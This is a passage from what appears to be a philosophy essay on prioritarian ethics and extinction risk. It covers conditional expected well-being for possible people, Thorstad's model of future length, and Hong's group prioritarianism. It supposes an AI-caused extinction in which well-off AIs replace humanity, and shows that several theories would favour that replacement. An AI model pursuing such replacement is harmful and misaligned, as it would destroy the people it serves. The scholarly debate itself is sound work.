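An ex post prioritarian who has chosen one of these forms has no further trouble with uncertainty, but an ex ante prioritarian must still decide what expected well-being to assign to someone who may never exist, a question Gustafsson raised about resolute planning.

The simplest answer is to count non-existence as zero, but this can go wrong for an ex ante prioritarian. Suppose that 100 billion people will live in the future for 80 good years each, but that each place could go to any of 100 possible people with equal chances. Each possible person then expects 0.8 years. If we take the square root of each person's expected years, the ten trillion possible people have a total ex ante score ten times as high as if we knew who the 100 billion would be. The future would become more valuable the less anyone could tell who would be in it, and the number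 of possible people is astronomically large because tiny events affect who is conceived. If γ is 1 or more, the score instead keeps falling as each person's chance shrinks.

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey grant that counting non-existence as zero is coherent. Some philosophers object that if existing is better for someone than never existing, then never existing would have been worse for her, which is absurd because there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey reply that such a comparison requires the person to exist, so existing can be better for someone who exists even though, had she never existed, that would not have been worse for her.

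Their objection is about fairness. Suppose that either Jane will exist with a well-being slightly above 70 or Kathy will exist with 70, and we can choose the probability of each. If non-existence counts as zero, making Jane certain to exist leaves Kathy with a terrible prospect, and a view that gives priority to poor prospects may imply that we should give Kathy nearly an even chance. That would be a good answer if both women were going to exist anyway and only one could have the good life. But if Kathy is never born, nobody has been wronged. It is clearly better to ensure that Jane exists, since she would be better off.

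Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey therefore propose considering only the people who exist in each outcome and using their expected well-being *conditional on existence*. If Jane would have a well-being of 70 in every outcome where she exists, her conditional expectation is 70, however unlikely she was to be born.

Their main example concerns Ann and Bob, only one of whom will exist, with equal chances. One policy gives a well-being of 60 to whoever is born, and the other gives 40 to Ann if she is born and 80 to Bob if he is. A utilitarian is indifferent, and an ordinary egalitarian has no reason to prefer either policy, since Ann and Bob will never both exist. A prioritarian using conditional expectations prefers the first policy, because they consider it more important to raise Ann from 40 to 60 than Bob from 60 to 80. Climate change has the same structure, because the amount of warming will affect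 who is born as well as how well they live.

The ex ante and ex post versions give the same value to prospects for people like Ann and Bob. Suppose that the next generation will have either 90 or 50 good years each, with both equally likely, depending on how AI turns out. If the same people will be born either way, each of them expects 70 years, and at γ = 1 an ex ante prioritarian values the prospect at 70 sure years, while an ex post prioritarian values it at 67. If AI also affects who is born, so that nobody would exist in both outcomes, one set of people expects 90 years conditional on existing and the other expects 50, and both versions value the prospect at 67.

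The proposal covers only cases in which the number of people is fixed, and extinction is not one of these. But it is easy to extend to extinction by combining conditional expectations with a critical level. Each future person then adds g(80) − g(l), multiplied by the probability that she exists, which is exactly what the ex post version gives. Using the four age groups, a critical level of 20 and 100 billion future lives, the break-even numbers of people losing five years each, for a 1 in a million cut in immediate extinction risk, are:

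| Rule | Counting people now alive | Counting future people too |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, γ = 1 | 56,000 | 1.65 million |
| Ex post, γ = 1 | 118,000 | 1.71 million |
| Ex ante, γ = 2 | 40,000 | 2.52 million |
| Ex post, γ = 2 | 319,000 | 2.79 million |

At γ = 1, the ex post number is now 4 per cent higher than the ex ante one, instead of twice as high. At γ = 2, it is 11 per cent higher, instead of eight times as high. The gap shrinks because future people count the same on both versions, and they outnumber the people who count differently. For someone who gives full weight to future lives, the choice between versions therefore matters little when weighing extinction against present harms, though it still matters for present harms that fall on unknown victims.

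Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey do not recommend prioritarianism for possible people. They compare two cases that it treats alike. In the first, Leo and Maria will both exist, and we can give them 40 and 80 or a lower equal amount. In the second, only one of Nona and Oliver will exist, with an even chance of each. We can arrange for Nona to have 40 if she exists and Oliver 80 if he does, or for whoever exists to have the equal amount. At γ = 1, a prioritarian accepts an equal amount as low as 56.6 in both cases. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think we should accept a lower equal amount for Leo and Maria than for Nona and Oliver, because only in the first case would anyone actually be worse off than somebody else.

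Nebel (2017) rejected their egalitarian answer in *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People* and sketched a person-affecting form of prioritarianism instead. A prioritarian can also reply, as Parfit did with his people at high altitude, that Oliver's never being born would not make Nona's life at 40 any easier for her. This dispute matters little for extinction, because people who are never born cannot be worse off than anyone.

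### How long would the future last?

The figure of 100 billion future lives is an assumption, and the actual number depends on what happens after the present danger. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that people who think the risk of extinction is high should expect a short future, which greatly reduces the value of preventing extinction now.

His simplest model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1 per cent, nearly a thousand. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk, without affecting later risks, lowers the chance of extinction by f × r. Surviving the century has an expected value of v/r, so the gain is f × v, which does not depend on r. Halving a risk of 20 per cent is therefore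 worth the same as halving a risk of 2 per cent, and removing all of this century's risk is worth one century.

This makes present victims relevant to the comparison again. Removing one trillionth of this century's risk would be worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and Thorstad says that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more. Lowering the risk by a fixed number of percentage points instead is worth less when the risk is higher, because the rest of the risk remains.

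The same reasoning applies to the prioritarian calculation. Suppose that ten billion people with 80 good years each are born every century for as long as humanity survives. At γ = 1 and a critical level of 20, a later extinction risk of 20 per cent per century gives an expected 40 billion future lives, which weigh 10 times as much as the deaths of eight billion people aged 40. A later risk of 0.1 per cent per century gives about ten trillion expected lives, which weigh about 2,500 times as much. Choosing between the ex ante and ex post versions changes the result far less than this difference in later risk does.

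Thorstad considers several ways to avoid his conclusion. Future centuries may be more valuable than this one because more people will live in them, or live better. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half as much as this century when the risk is 20 per cent, and 500 times as much when it is 0.02 per cent. Faster growth raises both figures, but a high risk then reduces the value of the cut by an even larger factor. Actions now might also reduce the risk in every later century, but a 10 per cent cut in every century's risk is worth only five ninths as much as this century if the risk would otherwise be 20 per cent.

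Thorstad thinks the most promising escape is the *time of perils* hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, though he argues that the evidence for it is weak. The hypothesis is that the risk is high now but will become very low if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Someone who thinks that AI is dangerous only while people are learning to build it safely, and that a safe advanced AI would then protect humanity from other dangers, accepts a version of this hypothesis. Someone who expects AI to remain dangerous, or other technologies to pose similar dangers later, should use the smaller figures.

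Thorstad's argument does not apply to the deaths of people now alive, because they have only decades left in which a later catastrophe could kill them. Someone pessimistic about later centuries can therefore keep the original break-even numbers and add a modest amount for the future.

### Replacement by better-off AIs

So far, extinction has meant that nobody lives afterwards. But if AI rather than an asteroid causes it, the AIs might remain and have lives that are good for them. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, asks whether this would make up for the loss of humanity. He takes up Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's idea that AIs might become *super-beneficiaries*, which turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than people do. He assumes for the sake of argument that AIs can have well-being.

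In Hong's example, the resources that support one happy human could support ten of these AIs, each with 100 times as much well-being. If it is better to replace one happy person with ten such AIs, it is better to replace a second, and so on until no humans are left. Hong shows that almost every theory that ranks outcomes by well-being, including prioritarianism, implies that each replacement is an improvement. If the moral value of a life is the square root of its well-being, the ten AIs together have 1,000 times the well-being of the person they replace and 100 times the moral value.

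The numbers used earlier give a similar result. With γ = 1 and a critical level of 20, a trillion AIs with 8,000 good years each would add about 6 trillion units of value if they replaced the 100 billion future people. Extinction would subtract 144 billion, counting both the lost future and the deaths of eight billion people aged 40. Both the ex ante and ex post versions would then recommend letting AI replace humanity, unless they counted only people now alive.

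Hong wants a theory based on well-being that forbids this. His *group prioritarianism* adds up the well-being within each group and applies the priority function to the group totals:

value of an outcome = g(total for AIs) + g(total for humans)

Once the AIs are very well off as a group, a small gain for humanity counts for more than a large gain for them. The best division gives humans about 0.1 per cent of all resources with a square root function and half with a logarithm, and the AIs get the rest.

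Hong argues that adding a new group should not by itself improve the world. Otherwise, a society could improve itself by slightly oppressing bald people, turning one group into two. He therefore holds that outcomes containing different groups cannot be ranked against each other. This gives nobody a reason to create the AIs. If people do create them, humanity has already existed and counts as a group in every outcome still possible, so wiping it out makes the world worse. His view also implies that forming a group through oppression does not make the world worse, which Hong concedes is unsavoury.

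Group prioritarianism also bears on present harms. Hong supports it with the case of two equally well-off and equally qualified candidates for a job, one of whom belongs to a historically marginalised group. An ordinary prioritarian has no reason to prefer either, but a group prioritarian prefers the candidate from the marginalised group, because a benefit to her also benefits a worse-off group. A group prioritarian can likewise give extra weight to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, although nothing suggests that his own lifetime well-being was low. Group prioritarianism is therefore closer than ex ante or ex post prioritarianism to what many critics of AI say about its victims.

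One problem with using group totals is that a small group has a low total even if its members are thriving. With a logarithm, a year lost by someone in a group of 40 million people who average 70 good years counts about 5.6 times as much as a year lost in a group of 200 million who average 78. The difference in average good years accounts for a factor of only 1.1, and the difference in group size accounts for the rest. Hong discusses an extreme case in which the theory would add one more mediocre life to a handful of royals instead of doubling the well-being of an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. He suggests that a different measure of group well-being might help, but also that theories which always favour the masses would have people give everything to insects.

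Hong also has to say which groups count. If each person is a group, his theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if all humans and AIs form one group, it becomes utilitarianism or something like it. He tentatively answers that groups matter when membership helps explain large differences in well-being, and that we have to settle the rest by our judgements about particular cases. This is reasonable for humans and AIs, but it leaves much open to dispute about present harms, where the same person belongs to many groups.

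Hong sets uncertainty aside. If we bring it back, the two versions disagree again, because humanity as a group is like a single patient such as Anandi, with one total that may turn out high or low. Suppose the total is 8.64 trillion good years if humanity survives (eight billion people now alive and 100 billion to come, at 80 each) and 320 billion if everyone dies now at 40. If g is a logarithm, a small risk of extinction weighs about 3.4 times as much when we apply g to the total in each outcome (ex post) as when we apply it to the expected total (ex ante). The gap almost disappeared when we counted future people one by one instead of as a group.
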